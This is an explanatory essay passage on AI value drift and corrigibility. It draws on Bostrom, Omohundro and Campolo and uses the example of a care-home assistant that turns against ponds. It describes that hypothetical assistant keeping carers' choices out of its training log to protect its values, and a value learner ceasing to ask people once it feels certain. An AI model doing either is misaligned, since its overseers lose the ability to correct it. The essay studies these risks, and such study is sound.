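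People who doubt that clever machines will be good often cite the orthogonality thesis, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The thesis implies that someone could build a brilliant planner that cares only about something trivial, but it doesn't establish how likely an agent trained on human data is to turn out that way.

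Bostrom also writes that the thesis could survive even if there were moral facts that motivated anyone who fully understood them, because an agent might be very good at planning without being able to grasp them. Campolo accepts a version of the thesis and thinks it is compatible with his own view that, for some agents, a quality overlapping with intelligence makes moral behaviour more likely. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejects orthogonality. He argues that a generally intelligent agent can't separate understanding the world from choosing its goals, so it will pursue only goals that make sense to it. Campolo finds this harder to defend, since it implies that nobody could build a general intelligence in any other way.

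Others use the name for a broader claim. Yudkowsky's version, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a reply to him, adds that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism is false. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat motivated to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure about. Bostrom's narrower thesis doesn't settle whether internalism is true. If it is false, the assistant could conclude that it should tell Mrs Hale the truth and feel no pull to do so.

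### When a departure is a mistake

Suppose the assistant has reasoned its way to giving wild animals' suffering a weight of 0.9, while people on reflection would give it 0.1. This is value drift relative to human moral views. Whether the assistant's weighting is also a mistake depends partly on what morality is.

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so an agent that departs from human views corrects them if it ends up closer to the truth. Suppose people give a moral consideration a weight of 0.1 and the agent comes to give it 0.9. If the true weight is 0.8, the agent has corrected a serious human error. If it is 0.4, the agent has moved in the right direction but gone too far, and is now further from the truth than people are. Nobody can measure the true weight, so a realist has to judge the departure by the quality of the reasoning behind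 it.

According to anti-realism, no moral truth exists independently of attitudes, so the standard for judging the assistant's conclusion has to come from somebody's attitudes. If that standard comes from people's attitudes, the assistant has corrected them when they would accept its conclusion after learning the facts and following the argument. If they would still reject it, the assistant has come to value something else, and they have no reason to defer to it even if its logic is sound.

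| Why the assistant disagrees with people | If realism is true | If people's attitudes set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| It knows a fact they don't, such as that tadpoles feel pain | Probably a correction | A correction, if the fact would change their minds |
| It has removed an exception from a principle | A correction only if the exception was the mistake | A correction only if they would rather give up the exception |
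| It started from a value nobody holds | Could be either | Drift |

The commenter who asked about uncertainty is an anti-realist who thinks of designing an ethical system as designing software for a society. On that view, surveys and conversations with people are the right evidence, and differences between cultures are informative. If morality is instead the same everywhere, a culture's influence on moral judgement can lead to errors. Campolo suggested that a few basic claims hold everywhere, such as that reducing pain for everyone is better than maximising it, while others depend on culture. An assistant that took Campolo's view would have to decide whether the answer to the pond question depends on culture before it could decide how much weight to give the residents' opinion.

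Realists and anti-realists agree on much in practice. Both count a conclusion as suspect if it rests on a false belief about tadpoles. Realists, too, should care whether thoughtful people accept the argument, because wide disagreement is some evidence of a bad step. The two views disagree when people understand the whole argument and still reject it. A realist can think the assistant may still be right, but an anti-realist who takes people as the standard can't.

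### Would the agent stay open to people?

If reasoning can lead an agent astray, people need to be able to correct the agent. But Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent with a goal will usually try to protect that goal from change. The agent judges any change by its current goal, and it would do less to achieve that goal if it were given a different one. In one of his examples, an agent that loves books has a strong reason to prevent anyone from altering it to enjoy burning them, because it would then destroy what it now treasures.

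An assistant that has turned against ponds is in a similar position. It can predict that another year of the carers' choices will pull it back towards their view and lead it to recommend ponds, which is a bad outcome by its present values. If it plans far enough ahead and can affect its own training, it has a motive to keep those choices out of the log.

But Omohundro's argument is about an agent whose goal is settled. A value learner of Dewey's kind is unsure which utility function is right, and to such an agent new evidence is a way of getting closer to its goal. In the earlier example, the assistant was 70% sure of the "refusal-first" function, and coming back later was worth 3.2. If it could find out which function was right before acting, it would come back later under "refusal-first", worth 5, and go ahead under "schedule-first", worth 4:

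value of acting after finding out = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7

Staying open to people is therefore worth 4.7 − 3.2 = 1.5 to it. At a probability of 0.99, the same calculation gives 4.99 − 4.94 = 0.05. If interrupting a carer to ask loses 0.1, the assistant stops asking. It has then closed itself to correction without trying to protect anything, and it would do so whether it had learned the truth or reasoned its way to an unjustified certainty. The calculation also assumes that people's answers reveal which function is right. An assistant that has decided people are biased about wild animals will see little value in asking them about the pond.

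Omohundro allowed for exceptions to agents' tendency to protect their goals, including agents whose goals refer to the goals themselves. A developer could use this by making the assistant value remaining correctable, so that protecting its values would mean protecting people's ability to change them. Campolo's monitoring mechanism relies on something similar. He expects an agent to leave the mechanism alone unless keeping it conflicts strongly with the agent's initial evaluation. Whether the agent can be moved from its starting values therefore still depends on those values, which he hopes will matter less.

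The agent in Campolo's later essay has a different reason to listen to people. It wants reliable ways to find out what is worth doing, and if its own reasoning isn't good enough, it will try to improve that reasoning or ask another reasoner. It therefore listens to people only as far as it considers them reliable. But Campolo also hopes that technology can improve our idea of what is good, and an agent that does this must sometimes keep to its view when most people disagree.

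Campolo also wants free agents to be hard to alter. A criminal can retrain an AI that follows instructions, or remove its ethical code. A free agent's values would rest on many beliefs that support each other, so changing them might mean retraining it from scratch. Campolo admits that this could also make the agent harder to adjust for good reasons. For example, a care home that found its assistant had reasoned badly about ponds would have as much trouble changing it as a criminal would.

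One way to limit the risk is to let the agent reason freely but restrict what it can do. Campolo points out that independent thought doesn't require freedom of action, and that even a chatbot that only answers yes or no could be a free agent. The care-home assistant could send the manager its argument against the pond while the rankings on the tablet still followed values the staff had approved. The manager could then check the argument for errors, and might find none. This works even if the assistant never doubts its conclusion, as long as it can't change the rankings itself or persuade the manager with a clever but faulty argument.
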